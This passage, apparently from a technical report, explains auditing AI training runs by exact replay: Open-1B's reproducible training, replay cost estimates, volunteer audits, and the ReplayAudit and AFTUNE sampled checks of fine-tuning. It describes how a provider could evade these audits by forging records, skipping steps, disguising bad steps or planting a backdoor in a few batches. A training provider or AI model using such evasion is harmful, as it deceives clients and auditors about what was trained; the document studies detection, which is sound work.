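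- Each GPU averaged the gradients from its six micro-batches. Call the results g₀ to g₄₇.
- Each machine averaged the results from its eight GPUs, adding them in numerical order. The first machine computed h₀ = (g₀ + g₁ + … + g₇)/8.
- The six machines combined their averages in pairs, as (((h₀ + h₁) + (h₂ + h₃)) + (h₄ + h₅))/6.

NVIDIA's communication library normally determines the order in which gradients are added. Donaghy and colleagues found that a single device could reproduce the library's sum across the GPUs in one machine to about one part in 10¹¹, but not bit for bit, so the hashes would not have matched. In their replacement, the GPUs first exchange pieces of the gradient without doing any arithmetic. Each GPU then sums its received pieces in a fixed order.

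The cluster and the audit program also had to divide in the same way. A CPU divides and rounds once, while an NVIDIA GPU may multiply by a rounded reciprocal. With three significant digits, dividing 5 by 6 gives 0.833, but rounding 1/6 to 0.167 and multiplying by 5 gives 0.835. Both the cluster and the audit program always multiply by the reciprocal.

Many sums inside each GPU are exact, so their order doesn't matter. Open-1B does most of its matrix multiplications with 8-bit whole numbers and adds the products as 32-bit integers. Each product is at most 16,384 in size, so a sum over all 16,384 tokens in a micro-batch can't exceed about 270 million, well below the 2.1 billion or so that a 32-bit integer can hold. The query gradient in attention uses 64-bit fixed-point numbers, which also add exactly. RepOps fixes the order of the remaining floating-point sums.

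### Replaying 48 GPUs on one device

The audit program uses one device to do the work of all 48 GPUs in turn:

1. It loads the last checkpoint before the step of interest, including the position in the data stream.
2. It selects the micro-batches that GPU 0 processed and computes their average gradient.
3. It does the same for GPUs 1 to 7, adding each result to a running total, and averages the total to get the first machine's gradient.
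4. It repeats this for the other five machines and combines the six gradients in the same pairs as the cluster did.
5. It applies the optimizer and compares the hash of the new state with the recorded one.

While summing one machine's gradients, the device needs to hold only the running total and the gradient it is currently computing. The program adds two machines' gradients as soon as they form a pair and can keep other partial results on disk until it needs them, so the device doesn't need to hold 48 gradients at once.

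According to Donaghy and colleagues, the program runs on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors. They don't report a timed replay on any of these, but their training speeds allow an estimate. One machine with eight H100s processed 42,100 tokens per second without hashing, or about 5,260 per GPU. A step in the main part of the run used 4,718,592 tokens, so one H100 would need

4,718,592/5,260 ≈ 897 seconds

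or about 15 minutes. Steps in the last tenth of the run's tokens were twice as large and would take twice as long.

| Replay on one H100 | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| One step in the main part of the run | 15 minutes |
| From a checkpoint to step 41,250 (50 steps) | 12 hours |
| To the step just before the next checkpoint (99 steps) | 1 day |
| The same 99 steps near the end of training | 2 days |
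| The whole run | 2.4 years |

A single GPU spends no time exchanging gradients with others, but it may spend more time moving data to and from disk, so the real figures could be higher or lower. An ordinary computer would be much slower. Based on the reported utilization, a main-phase step takes about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations, so a processor that sustained a trillion operations per second would need about 15 hours per step.

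### Six restarts

Gensyn had to restart the run six times. Each restart began from the latest checkpoint and repeated the steps that the previous segment had completed after it. Donaghy and colleagues compared the hashes from both passes and say that this validated the restarts.

This is the only test of replay that Donaghy and colleagues report from the run itself. It is demanding because the hashes cover the data, weights, gradients and optimizer state, so a mistake in restoring any of these would have produced a different hash. But with a checkpoint every 100 steps, six restarts can have repeated at most about 600 steps, less than 1% of the run. Donaghy and colleagues don't say how many hashes they compared. The comparisons also came from the original cluster, so they don't test replay on a different kind of processor.

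For the steps that Gensyn never repeated, the hashes record whatever the cluster computed, including any undetected hardware errors. A replay on healthy hardware would expose those errors, but not an error in the training code, because it runs the same code. In an earlier version of the run, the developers were monitoring the size of the gradients and noticed it rising slowly after about 116 billion tokens. Donaghy and colleagues traced this to their 8-bit attention kernel, which was returning zero for every query gradient. An auditor using the same kernel would have got the same zeros and matching hashes.

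### Slower training and a weaker model

Donaghy and colleagues also timed the same architecture in ordinary PyTorch, using 16-bit arithmetic and optimized kernels. PyTorch was 6.8 times as fast as Open-1B's 8-bit RepOps code on one machine and 5.2 times as fast on six. The gap narrowed partly because the slow network between machines slowed PyTorch more. With a faster network, the gap might be closer to the one-machine figure.

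Neither comparison includes hashing. At every step, the cluster copied the training state from the GPUs to ordinary memory and computed the hashes there. This took about 6 seconds, out of 28 for a typical step in the main part of the run, and added up to about 5.6 of the 27.8 days of training. With hashing included, Open-1B trained 6.7 times more slowly than PyTorch would have on the same six machines, where PyTorch could have processed all 400 billion tokens in about four days.

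A developer could record the hashes less often, because reproducibility doesn't depend on them. Hashing every tenth step would cut the average overhead to about 0.6 seconds per step, but an auditor could trace a mismatch only to within ten steps. Donaghy and colleagues instead plan to compute the hashes on the GPUs, which they expect to remove nearly all of the overhead.

The fixed-order sum between machines took less time, at 2.6 seconds per step. Pairing works best when the number of machines is a power of two. In a separate test of the sum, the fixed-order method took 1.6 times as long as NVIDIA's library with four machines and 3.5 times as long with six.

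Open-1B's training used about 5% of the GPUs' theoretical computing power, compared with 27% for PyTorch on the same six machines. At the measured speeds, 16-bit RepOps would have added about two weeks to the run.

However, training in 8 bits probably made the model worse. At the end of training, Open-1B's loss was about 0.2 nats higher than that of a PyTorch model trained in 16 bits with the same architecture, recipe and data order. The probability it gave the correct next token was therefore about 18% lower, as a geometric average. The two runs also used different software, but nothing suggests that exact repetition itself harms learning.

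Open-1B also scored lower than OLMo 2 1B on most benchmarks, averaging 25.4 against 31.9. OLMo 2 1B was trained on ten times as much data, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the 8-bit format. Donaghy and colleagues say the slowdown was one reason they trained on so few tokens, so it contributed indirectly to the lower scores.

### What an auditor can inspect

Gensyn benefits commercially if customers trust its technology for verifiable computation, though this doesn't make the Open-1B results wrong. Arun and colleagues developed RepOps for a market in which developers would buy computing power from strangers and need to check the results. In April 2026, Gensyn launched Delphi, a platform where people bet on the answers to questions and AI models decide the outcomes (Gensyn, 2026). According to Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing*, anyone can rerun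 these decisions to check them, and part of the trading fees goes toward buying back the network's crypto token.

Donaghy and colleagues say they released the training and evaluation code and the audit program, but they describe RepOps, the library that does most of the calculations, as proprietary. Gensyn also uses RepOps in a related product that runs finished models. According to its documentation, that product's scripts are open source, but users download other components from Gensyn's servers under the company's license. If Gensyn distributes RepOps for Open-1B the same way, auditors can run the library but may be unable to read its source code.

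This limits what a matching hash can prove. If RepOps contained a hidden instruction that altered the weights, the original run and the replay would both execute it. An auditor could check parts of the library from outside by giving it test inputs. The 8-bit matrix products are the easiest to check because their sums are exact, so any other reliable library should give the same answer. To check the floating-point operations, the auditor would need to reproduce Gensyn's conventions exactly.

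Future auditors of Open-1B will probably also need the version of RepOps that produced the run. Version 0.6.0 of a related Gensyn product changed the exact output of one normalization kernel, so some results from version 0.5.0 may fail verification in later versions. In its documentation, Gensyn tells users to check old results with the version that produced them.

### An audit shared among volunteers

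Since one person can't reasonably spend 2.4 years replaying the run, Donaghy and colleagues propose dividing the work among many volunteers. Each would replay a small part and report whether the hashes matched. If the seed produces the first recorded state, and every step leads from one recorded state to the next, then the whole run produces the released model.

Volunteers can start only from a stored checkpoint, so the natural unit of work is an interval of 100 steps. The run has 810 of these intervals, including a shorter one at the end. With one H100 for each interval, volunteers could check most of the run in about a day and the rest in two. This would take about 880 GPU-days, compared with about 1,330 for the original training. The replay estimate is lower because the GPUs don't have to wait for one another and because it leaves out hashing.

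Volunteers would need to cover nearly every interval to rule out tampering. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers. If the developer secretly added such examples in one interval, replays of all the other intervals would still match. Volunteers who replayed 81 of the 810 intervals at random would have only a 10% chance of catching the tampering.

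The reports also need checking, because the correct hashes are public and a volunteer could copy them and claim a match without replaying the interval. Donaghy and colleagues don't propose a safeguard against this. Several volunteers could replay each interval, but this would multiply the computation. If one of them reported a mismatch, the dispute procedure in *Verde* could find the first operation where the results differed.

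By early October 2026, no outside group appeared to have published an audit of Open-1B. Even a small one would test the main claim, that other hardware can exactly reproduce steps from the H100 cluster. For example, someone could replay a few steps on an Apple computer and an AMD or Intel processor and publish the timings and hashes.

A complete audit would show that the declared data and code produced the model, but it would not show that the data was harmless. Replays would not detect a malicious page that was already in one of the public sources. Auditors would at least know that Open-1B's 332 million documents were the right ones to search.

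### Larger models and secret data

Open-1B is small enough to replay on one device. Its weights and Adam's two averages take 10 bytes per parameter, or about 16 GB, so they fit in the 80 GB of memory on an H100. DeepSeek-V4 has about a thousand times as many parameters, so in the same formats it would need about 16 TB, the combined memory of 200 H100s. An audit program could load parts of the model from disk as needed, but nobody has shown that this would be practical at that scale.

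Open-1B also didn't test replay with tensor or context parallelism, which large runs use but it did not need. Its GPUs split the storage of the training state, but each processed its own examples through the whole model. The model also had no mixture-of-experts layers. Gensyn's documentation lists reproducible kernels for experts and for stochastic rounding, but those are part of its software for running finished models.

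The run was simpler than many production runs in other respects. It used one type of GPU, one layout and one text length throughout, and it involved only pretraining. A replay of reinforcement learning would also have to reproduce or reload the text that the model generated during training.

The shared audit requires every participant to have the training data. Open-1B's sources were already public, so Gensyn could publish the complete training set. A developer that keeps its data secret could share it only with trusted auditors, or let them work on its own machines. Far fewer people could then take part, and they would have to supply or borrow the computing power that Donaghy and colleagues hoped volunteers would provide between them.

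## Trial audits that replay sampled intervals of fine-tuning

An auditor who can't recruit hundreds of volunteers can replay a random sample of the run instead. Three research groups tested this in 2026 on fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. All three considered a client who supplies the data, pays a provider to do the training and wants to know whether the provider did the agreed work. The provider could save money by skipping steps or starting from a cheaper model, or it could plant a backdoor.

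ReplayAudit, Xia and colleagues' system, requires the replay to match the original exactly. *OVIG* follows much the same sequence but accepts small numerical differences.

### Commit, seal, sample and replay

An audit with ReplayAudit has five stages:

1. Before training, the client and the provider agree on the base model, the dataset and the settings, and publish hashes that commit them to these.
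2. After every training step, the provider hashes a short record of it. The record contains hashes of the batch and of the full training state before and after the step, as well as the loss, the learning rate and the size of the weight update. It also contains the hash of the previous record, so nobody can remove or reorder steps later. Every few steps, the provider saves a checkpoint.
3. At the end, the provider seals the run by sending the auditor hashes that cover all the records and the final weights. The auditor acknowledges the seal.
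4. Only then does the auditor draw steps at random.
5. For each drawn step, the provider hands over the last checkpoint before it, together with the batches and records in between. The auditor checks the checkpoint against its hash, replays up to the drawn step and compares every result along the way with the records. A single mismatch is enough to reject the run.

If the provider knew before sealing which steps would be drawn, it could run those properly and fake the rest. It could also prepare several seals and submit whichever one led to a harmless draw, so the auditor must accept only one seal. In the full design, the random numbers come from a public source that releases them after the seal, and neither side can choose them. The prototype generated random numbers locally.

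The auditor has to start the replay from a checkpoint, even though every step is recorded. Suppose the provider made up the training state after step 7 and trained honestly from there. If the auditor replayed only step 8 from that state, the result would match the record. Starting from the checkpoint at step 5 exposes the forgery because the auditor recomputes step 7 on the way. An earlier version of Xia and colleagues' checking program left out the steps between the checkpoint and the step being checked, and it accepted forged records of this kind.

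A replay that starts from the checkpoint at step 10 would also miss the forgery, because that checkpoint already contains its effects.

### The chance of drawing a bad step

Suppose k of the N steps in a run are bad, and the auditor draws s different steps, with every step equally likely. There are C(N, s) possible samples, where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from N. Of these, C(N − k, s) contain no bad step. The chance of drawing at least one is therefore

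P = 1 − C(N − k, s)/C(N, s)

For a run of 200 steps and a sample of 10, a single bad step has a 10/200 chance of being in the sample, or 5%. With five bad steps, the chance that all ten draws miss is

195/200 × 194/199 × … × 186/191 ≈ 0.772

so P is 22.8%.

| Bad steps out of 200 | Chance of drawing one in 10 draws | Draws needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 180 |
| 5 | 22.8% | 74 |
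| 10 | 40.9% | 41 |

The audit can do better than this because each replay also passes through the steps before the drawn one. With a checkpoint every five steps, the auditor catches a bad step in the middle of an interval by drawing either that step or one of the two after it. If there are five such steps in different intervals, the auditor can catch one by drawing any of 15 steps instead of only five. This raises the chance of catching at least one from 22.8% to 55%. Xia and colleagues also report 55% for one of their cases.

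In a long training run, the number of draws an auditor needs depends mainly on the share of steps that were altered. If a provider altered 1% of 80,000 steps, about 230 draws would give a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. If it altered only five steps, the same chance would require about 29,500 draws. Sampling therefore works well against a provider that skips work to save money, because it has to skip many steps to save much, but poorly against a backdoor that needs only a few batches. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* accepts this limit for any check that requires much less computation than the original training, and concentrates on detecting larger changes to the data.

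A penalty can make up for a low chance of detection. If the provider gains G when it gets away with cheating and loses L when the auditor catches it, cheating loses money on average once

L/G > (1 − P)/P

The loss has to be more than 19 times the gain at a 5% chance of detection, and more than about 1.45 times the gain at 40.9%. This assumes that someone can enforce the penalty and that the provider cares only about money, which may not be true of someone planting a backdoor.

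### Exact replay of small adapters

Xia and colleagues tested ReplayAudit with LoRA, which freezes the base model and trains small extra matrices called adapters. The auditor needs only one copy of the base model, and each checkpoint contains just the adapters and the other state needed to resume training. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, a checkpoint took about 61 MB. With all the weights trained, each checkpoint would have taken around 84 GB, about 1,400 times as much, to store the weights and Adam's two averages as 32-bit numbers.

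With checkpoints this small, the provider could easily save one every five steps. Hashing the training state added less than 1% to the time of each step, whereas in Open-1B it took about a fifth of each step.

The researchers replayed 2,100 steps, and every one matched bit for bit. They replayed three 300-step runs on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, three on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and one on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The replays used the same type of GPU and the same software as the training, so they don't show that the results would match on other hardware.

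Deterministic kernels made training 9% to 13% slower on texts of 512 tokens. On longer texts, the total slowdown for the 7-billion-parameter model was much larger, at 26% for 1,024 tokens and 50% for 2,048. Attention takes up more of the work in longer texts, so slow deterministic attention kernels are a likely cause. A provider with faster attention kernels, like those Meituan developed, might lose less time.

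In one trial, the researchers ran the whole procedure on the 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps. Before training, they planted a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The checking program drew ten steps at random, including 35 and 51. It accepted the first seven and then rejected step 35, where the provider had reported an update size of zero and the replay gave 0.085. By then it had replayed 34 steps in 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the original training. The researchers then chose steps 19 and 51 for checking, and the program rejected both. They made only one random draw, so the trial shows that the procedure works but not how often it would catch cheating.

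### Guided and uniform draws

ReplayAudit normally ranks steps by how unusual their reported changes in loss and update sizes are, then draws about four fifths of its sample from the top 15% and the rest from the remaining steps.

Whether the ranking helps depends on how the provider cheats. Xia and colleagues ran six 200-step trials with five bad steps in each. In three trials, the provider used four times the agreed learning rate on the bad steps, and the top 15% of the ranking contained 9 of the 15 bad steps. In the other three, the provider skipped the update on the bad steps, and the top 15% contained only 1 of the 15.

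They then measured how long audits took on a 100-step run of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For each kind of cheating, they calculated how many draws would give at least a 90% chance of hitting a bad step, and timed audits with that many draws on an honest run:

| Cheating to be caught | Uniform draws | Guided draws | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate too high on 5 steps | 37 draws, 265 seconds | 12 draws, 135 seconds | −49% |
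| Learning rate too high on 10 steps | 20 draws, 189 seconds | 6 draws, 63 seconds | −67% |
| 5 skipped updates | 37 draws, 265 seconds | 46 draws, 365 seconds | +38% |

The researchers calculated the number of draws knowing which steps were bad, which a real auditor wouldn't know. The provider also writes the reports that determine the ranking, so it could make its bad steps look ordinary, though the false reports would fail the check if the auditor drew them. When the researchers simulated this for a 200-step run with five bad steps, the guided method needed 92 draws and the uniform method needed 74. Uniform draws are the safer choice for an auditor who doesn't know what kind of cheating to expect.

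The absolute times are less impressive than the percentages. The program replays each drawn step separately, even when the intervals overlap, so checking all 100 steps meant replaying 395 steps and took 766 seconds. At that rate, a single pass through the whole run would check every step in roughly 200 seconds, less time than the uniform audit with 37 draws took. The timings were also noisy because several jobs shared a machine. Three audits with two draws each took 45, 245 and 250 seconds. An auditor may as well replay everything for a run this short, since sampling becomes worthwhile only when the run is much longer than the sample.

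### AFTUNE's blocks of layers and steps

ReplayAudit gives the auditor the weights and the data, which a provider with a secret model won't agree to. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) describes AFTUNE, which keeps the weights with the provider and runs the check in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that is meant to be secure even against the machine's owner. The environment can prove to the client which program it is running, and the client learns only the result of the check.

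In the tests, the secure processor had 16 GB of memory, too little to train a large model. AFTUNE therefore divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps, such as four layers for eight steps. At every step, the provider stores and hashes the values that pass forward and the gradients that pass backward between neighboring blocks. It also hashes each block's weights and optimizer state at the block's start and end. With this information, the secure processor can recompute one block without the rest of the model.

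The provider computes these hashes itself, so the client needs some reason to trust them. Each block's output is the next block's input, so the blocks form a chain. The chain starts from data the client has hashed and a hash of the base model, which the provider must publish before any contract exists.

In an ordinary check, the secure processor compares its results with the stored numbers and accepts small differences, because a CPU is rechecking what a GPU computed. To save space, the provider can store the weights less often, for example every 64 steps instead of every eight. Checking a block in between then requires replaying the run from the last stored weights to the start of that block. Only a hash of the original weights for that step remains, so the replay has to match bit for bit, which requires deterministic computation and the same hardware and software. A provider that uses sparse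 checkpoints therefore gives up much of the freedom that the tolerance was meant to allow.

Some models contain operations with no deterministic version on the available hardware, as Jin and colleagues found with the vision model DINOv2-Giant. AFTUNE puts the affected layers in separate blocks and stores their weights at every block boundary, while the other layers keep the sparse schedule. Because the provider has stored the values that pass between blocks, it should be able to replay the deterministic layers without rerunning the nondeterministic ones.

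Those stored values take up a lot of space, however. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,048 examples in 128 steps. With weights stored every 64 steps, the records came to 146 GB. Training only small adapters still produced 115 GB, so most of the space went to values passing between blocks, not to checkpoints. These values accumulate at every step, so the method would need a great deal of storage for a long pretraining run. An auditor who can load the whole model doesn't need these values.

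With blocks of four layers and eight steps, recording slowed fine-tuning by 21% for the Llama model and 17% for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The secure processor needed about 48 seconds to check one block of the Llama run. The run had at least 128 blocks, so checking them one after another would take more than an hour and a half, compared with 76 seconds for the training itself. Several secure processors could share the work, but sampling is more important here than for an auditor with GPUs.

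Jin and colleagues calculated how likely a sample would be to catch different kinds of cheating:

- If the provider skipped a quarter of the steps, checking 5% of the blocks would detect it with a probability of 87%.
- If it altered a tenth of the model's parameters at a single step, checking half the blocks would detect it only half the time.
- If it secretly replaced training examples, the auditor could concentrate on the blocks where data enters the model. For a published attack with 1,401 poisoned examples, checking 10% of these blocks would give a 90% chance of detection.

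Clients are advised to wait until training has finished before checking anything. If a client starts earlier, the provider can watch when the secure processor is active and may learn which blocks the client tends to choose.

### What an exact match proves

Suppose an auditor replays the declared steps from the checkpoint at step 41,000 and gets exactly the stored checkpoint at step 42,000. Billions of numbers would not match by chance, so the declared data, settings and code do lead from one checkpoint to the other. The match is also good evidence that the regenerated weights at step 41,250 are the same as the original run's, because an undeclared batch or a different learning rate anywhere in the interval would almost certainly have changed the result at step 42,000.

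The stored checkpoints may not come from the run the auditor is asking about. A developer could train one model on undeclared data, train another on clean data and hand over only the records of the clean run. Every replay would match, and the auditor would learn nothing about the other model. A hash recorded during the original run helps. If the developer gave an outsider the hash for step 41,250 when the run reached that step, and the regenerated state has the same hash, that state belongs to the run the developer was reporting on at the time. A log that only the developer holds is weaker evidence, because the developer could rewrite it together with the checkpoints.

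The audit also depends on how the initial weights were chosen. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* requires a training record to be faithful, meaning that the declared training produces the recorded checkpoints, and unique, meaning that the developer can't find other data that would lead to the same weights. Replay tests only whether the record is faithful. In the crudest fraud, the developer declares that the finished weights were the random initial weights, which leaves no training to replay. A subtler developer could choose initial weights near the finished ones, or construct batches whose gradients push the model toward them. The paper therefore requires that the developer choose neither the initial weights nor the data order.

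*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust for training data, describes a related way to cheat. A developer could train on privately scraped data first and then on the trust's data. A replay of the second stage would match perfectly. To rule this out, the auditor has to trace the checkpoints back to random initial weights. Audits of fine-tuning go back only to the base model, so they provide no evidence about how its developer trained it.

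Even a complete chain doesn't rule out contributions from other runs. The declared data may include text that an undeclared model wrote, and the developer may have chosen the settings after dozens of discarded runs. A replay uses the data and settings as given, so it doesn't reveal where they came from.

A match also does not show that the data was harmless, and the same limit applies to Open-1B. In Xia and colleagues' simulations, the audits detected none of the poisoned examples that were already in the agreed dataset. This was expected, because the provider had trained exactly as declared.

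A match also covers only the computation the auditor repeated. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) gives an example from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by acting in an environment. The audit replays the environment's responses to the recorded actions but doesn't rerun the learning. An exact match shows that the record is intact and that the environment can reproduce it, but not that the claimed training procedure produced it. Similarly, a sampled audit provides no direct evidence about the intervals it skipped.

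Users may not get the model that the auditor checked. A client who receives the final weights can compare their hash with the one in the seal. If the provider runs the model on its own servers, the client sees only the answers, and the provider could be using a cheaper model. AFTUNE has a separate check for this, in which the provider stores and hashes some intermediate values for each request, and the secure processor can recompute the layers between them. In the tests, this slowed the language models' responses by 4% to 15%. To find out what users had access to, an auditor who regenerates the weights from step 41,250 would need a record of this kind, made while the model was in service.

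## The cost of storing weights against recomputing them

Xia and colleagues trained adapters small enough to save often, but a checkpoint from pretraining a trillion-parameter model takes about 10 TB. Keeping fewer checkpoints saves storage, but each replay takes longer, and the developer has to train with deterministic kernels, which are slower.

### The cheapest spacing

Suppose storing the full training state after every step costs S over the period in which auditors may ask for it. Storing only every g-th state then costs S/g.

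If an auditor asks for a random step, the replay takes (g − 1)/2 steps on average. With g = 4, for example, the step lies 0, 1, 2 or 3 steps after a stored checkpoint, which averages 1.5. If auditors make Q requests and each replayed step costs c, replay costs Qc(g − 1)/2 in total.

The developer also pays the reproducibility overhead. If ordinary training costs T and exact repetition adds a fraction r to it, the whole bill is

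rT + S/g + Qc(g − 1)/2

The developer pays the first term on the entire run, even if no auditor ever asks for anything. The other two terms pull in opposite directions as g grows, and their sum is smallest at

g = √(2S/(Qc))

At that spacing, storage and replay cost almost the same. If the number of requests quadruples, the best spacing halves. A developer can't know Q in advance, but a rough guess is good enough, because using twice or half the best spacing raises the combined cost of storage and replay by only about a quarter.

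Xia and colleagues used a similar model to choose their own checkpoint spacing. An audit has to recompute the step it draws even if that step has a checkpoint, so their average replay is (g + 1)/2 steps. They also counted the time spent writing checkpoints during training. For their 7-billion-parameter model, they estimated that writing a checkpoint after every step would take 4.8% of the training time. Writing one every five steps would take about 1%, and an audit with ten draws would then replay about 28 steps. Writing one every ten steps would take 0.5%, but the audit would replay about 47. They wanted to keep the writing time below 2% and chose a spacing of five steps.

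The formula assumes that requests are scattered over the run. A complete audit replays every step once, whatever the checkpoint spacing. Related requests can also require less replay than scattered ones. For example, a binary search for the step between 41,000 and 42,000 where a behavior first appeared starts by replaying 500 steps to reach step 41,500. If the behavior is already there, the auditor returns to the stored checkpoint and replays 250 steps to reach 41,250. Otherwise, the auditor continues from 41,500 for another 250. Each further test takes half as much replay as the one before, so the whole search takes about 1,000 steps, whereas ten unrelated requests would take about 5,000.

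### Open-1B's storage and slowdown

Of the 10 bytes per parameter in Open-1B's 16 GB state, two hold the weight and eight hold Adam's averages.

This comparison assumes round, illustrative prices of $20 per terabyte per month for storage, or $1,200 per terabyte over five years, and $3 per hour for an H100. Replaying a step in the main part of the run takes 15 minutes on one H100, so it costs about $0.75.

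| States kept | Storage | Cost over five years | Average replay on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 1.3 PB | $1.56 million | None |
| Every 10th | 130 TB | $156,000 | 1 hour |
| Every 100th | 13 TB | $15,600 | 12 hours |
| Every 1,000th | 1.3 TB | $1,600 | 5 days |

On the original 48 GPUs, an average request at the actual spacing of 100 would take only 23 minutes but use about 18 GPU-hours instead of 12, because the recorded step time includes hashing and communication between GPUs.

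For 100 requests in five years, the cheapest spacing between saved checkpoints would be about 200 steps, with storage and replay costing roughly $7,700 each. The spacing actually used would be the cheapest if there were about 420 requests.

The slowdown from reproducible kernels cost much more than storing the checkpoints. At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues measured, the run would have taken about 4,700 GPU-hours in ordinary PyTorch and 24,500 with reproducible kernels, excluding hashing. The extra 19,800 hours cost about $59,500. The stored checkpoints added $15,600, for a total of about $75,000.

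For the same money, the developer could have trained in PyTorch, saved the full state every 21 steps, and kept each copy for five years. An auditor could then test a model within ten steps of any requested one without replaying anything. That would be close enough for many capability tests, but not for an auditor who needs the exact step. Storing the state at every step would cost about 20 times as much as the slowdown and checkpoints together.

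The extra checkpoints also would not show that the declared data produced the model. The slower training method makes it possible to check that on many kinds of hardware. A developer who only wants to regenerate weights on the same type of GPU can use a less expensive method. Deterministic kernels that slowed the PyTorch run by 2% would have added about $280 to its cost.

### A dense model with a trillion parameters

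A dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token, might have a trillion parameters and train on 20 trillion tokens, in 500,000 steps of 40 million tokens each. At 10 bytes per parameter, its state would take up 10 TB and cost $12,000 to store for five years. Storing the state at every step would take 5 million TB and cost $6 billion.

At six operations per parameter per token, one step takes 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of its theoretical speed, a step uses 167 GPU-hours and costs $500. The whole run costs $250 million.

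The table uses three levels of overhead. Well-tuned deterministic kernels might add about 2%, 15% is slightly more than ReplayAudit's overhead on short texts, and 400% corresponds to Open-1B's fivefold slowdown. The overhead also applies during replay, so it raises the cost of each replayed step by the same percentage. The figures assume 100 requests in five years.

| Overhead | Extra training cost | Cheapest spacing | Storage and replay | Spacing the same total would buy without replay |
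|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $5 million | 485 steps | $25 million | 202 steps |
| 15% | $38 million | 457 steps | $26 million | 94 steps |
| 400% | $1 billion | 219 steps | $55 million | 6 steps |

With an overhead of 2%, replay lets auditors have any 100 of the 500,000 states for the price of storing every 202nd state. If that money went to storage alone, the nearest stored model could be 101 steps away from the one they asked for. At 15%, the overhead is the largest item, but the total is still only about a quarter of the cost of training. At 400%, replay isn't worth the expense, because the same money would store every sixth state.

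The price of a replayed step may also change over the five years. Newer GPUs usually do more work per dollar, but a run that is only deterministic has to be replayed on the original type of GPU, which may become scarce and expensive. A bitwise reproducible run can be replayed on the cheapest supported hardware, which offsets a little of its overhead.

Write speed also limits how often checkpoints can be saved. On 10,000 H100s, each step of this run would take a minute. Saving every state would require writing 167 GB per second for nearly a year, while saving every 485th state would average about a third of a gigabyte per second.

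### Tokens per step, and mixture-of-experts models

The trillion-parameter model costs far more to store and replay than Open-1B, but the ratio of storage cost to replay cost is similar for both. Storing one state of the trillion-parameter model for five years costs as much as replaying 24 of its training steps, compared with 26 steps for Open-1B.

For dense models, the number of parameters has no effect on this balance. With P parameters and b tokens per step, a stored state takes 10P bytes and a replayed step takes 6Pb operations. Dividing one by the other gives

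6Pb/10P = 0.6b operations per byte

P cancels, leaving only the tokens per step. Open-1B used 4.7 million tokens per step, about an eighth as many as the large model, so its replays should be far cheaper relative to storage, but its slow kernels offset almost all of that advantage.

Doubling the tokens in each step doubles the compute needed to replay a step. If the total number of tokens stays the same, this also halves the number of steps and therefore S. The best checkpoint spacing is then half as many steps but the same number of tokens.

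In a mixture-of-experts model, the balance shifts toward replay. A checkpoint has to contain every expert, but each token passes through only a few of them. If A is the number of parameters that process each token, the ratio becomes

0.6b × A/P operations per byte

Suppose the trillion-parameter model uses only 50 billion parameters for each token. Its state still costs $12,000 to store, but a replayed step now costs $25 instead of $500, so storing one state costs as much as replaying 480 steps. With 100 requests and an overhead of 2%, the cheapest spacing between stored states is about 2,200 steps. Storage and replay together cost $5.5 million, and the overhead adds only $250,000.

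These figures assume that the GPUs work as efficiently as they do on a dense model. Real replays would cost more, because sending tokens between experts on different GPUs takes time. Mixture-of-experts models have the most to gain from exact replay, but they are also the least tolerant of errors and harder to replay correctly, because a rounding difference can make the router choose a different expert.

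### Saving weights without the optimizer state

An auditor needs only the weights to run a capability test. In Open-1B, the weights take up 2 of the 10 bytes per parameter in a full checkpoint. Storing them after every step would take 261 TB and cost about $313,000 over five years. That is a fifth of the cost of storing the full state after every step, but still four times the cost of the slowdown and checkpoints that replay requires. Storing the weights every tenth step would cost $31,000.

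The savings can be larger in runs that keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights. Their full state takes 12 bytes per parameter (four for the master copy and eight for Adam's averages), while a 16-bit copy for testing still takes two.

A weights-only copy can't restart training, but it can supplement full checkpoints. Suppose a developer saves the full state every 500 steps and only the weights every 100 steps in between. At 10 bytes per parameter for the full state and 2 for the weights, each 500 steps takes 10 + 4 × 2 = 18 bytes per parameter, compared with 50 if the developer saved the full state every 100 steps. An auditor can test the saved weights immediately and reach any other step by replaying from the full checkpoint before it.

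If a replay fails, the extra copies also show how far off it was and in which layers.

### Saving only the differences

Developers can also save only what changed since the last checkpoint. *Efficiently Managing Deep Learning Models in a Distributed Environment* (Strassenburg, Tolovski and Rabl, 2022) tests this with MMlib, a library for storing many related models. MMlib hashes each layer, arranges the hashes in a tree to find the layers that have changed, and saves only those. When only the last layer of ResNet-152, an image classifier with 60 million parameters, was retrained, the method reduced storage by 95.6%. It barely reduced storage when the whole model was retrained, because every layer had changed.

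Pretraining changes every layer, but many individual weights may stay the same. By the end of Open-1B's run, the learning rate had fallen to 0.000045, and Adam could move a weight by little more than that in one step. BF16 numbers between 1/64 and 1/32 are about 0.00012 apart, and a change of less than half that gap rounds back to the original value, so weights of this size or larger stay unchanged. Two late checkpoints would therefore have many identical weights, and a file of their differences would compress well.

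Storing only the differences between checkpoints 100 steps apart would save little space for Adam's running averages. After 100 steps, the average of gradients retains 0.9¹⁰⁰ of its old value, or about 0.003%, and the average of squared gradients retains about 0.6%. Nearly all their digits have changed, so the differences take almost as much space as the averages themselves. The averages make up 80% of Open-1B's state, so even if the weights compressed to nothing, a full checkpoint would shrink by only a fifth.

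Rounding the averages from 32 bits to 8 would shrink a full checkpoint from 10 bytes per parameter to 4. But a replay from the rounded state would not match the original run, because the first update would differ. The developer could fix this by loading the rounded state back into the original run at each checkpoint, so that both runs continue from the same numbers. This would disturb training slightly each time, and the developer would have to test whether it made the model worse.

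### Saving more often in chosen periods
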